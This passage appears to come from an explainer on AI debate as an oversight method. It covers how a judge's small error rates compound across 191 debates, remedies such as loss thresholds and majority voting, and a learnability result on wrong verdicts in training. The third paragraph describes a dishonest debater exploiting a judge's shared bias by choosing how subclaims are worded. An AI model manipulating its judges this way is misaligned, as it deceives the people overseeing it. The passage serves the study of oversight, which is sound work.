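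Repeating the debate makes the judge's errors more serious. In the example with 191 debates, suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true basic subclaims, and that these errors are independent. An honest proposer would then win all 191 debates only about 15% of the time. For the proposer's risk of losing to stay below 5%, the judge could wrongly reject only about one in 3,700 true basic subclaims.

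One remedy is to tolerate a few losses. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false subclaims, an honest proposer loses about 10 debates in 1,000, and a dishonest one at least 25. A developer could set the threshold between these figures, but would have to run five times as many debates. Chen and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to rephrase a question, or to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three people each err independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The honest proposer's risk of losing at least one of 191 debates then falls from 85% to about 5.5%, while the number of human answers rises from 191 to 573.

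Neither remedy works when people share a mistaken belief. In the forum discussion, one commenter imagined judges who always consider claims with negative sentiment improbable. A debater could exploit this bias by choosing how to word the subclaims. Irving replied that such a bias can make the result unsafe even if the debate protocol works perfectly, because a full examination of every subclaim would contain the same errors.

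Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate damage in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study a learner that sees a judge's verdicts on debates but never the correct answers. They construct problems in which the best learner makes a fixed number of mistakes if all the verdicts are right, but each wrong verdict can cause several more. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the share of mistakes eventually falls to about the share of wrong labels, but in these problems it may stay above the share of wrong verdicts. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge who is right 99% of the time will produce a model that is equally accurate.
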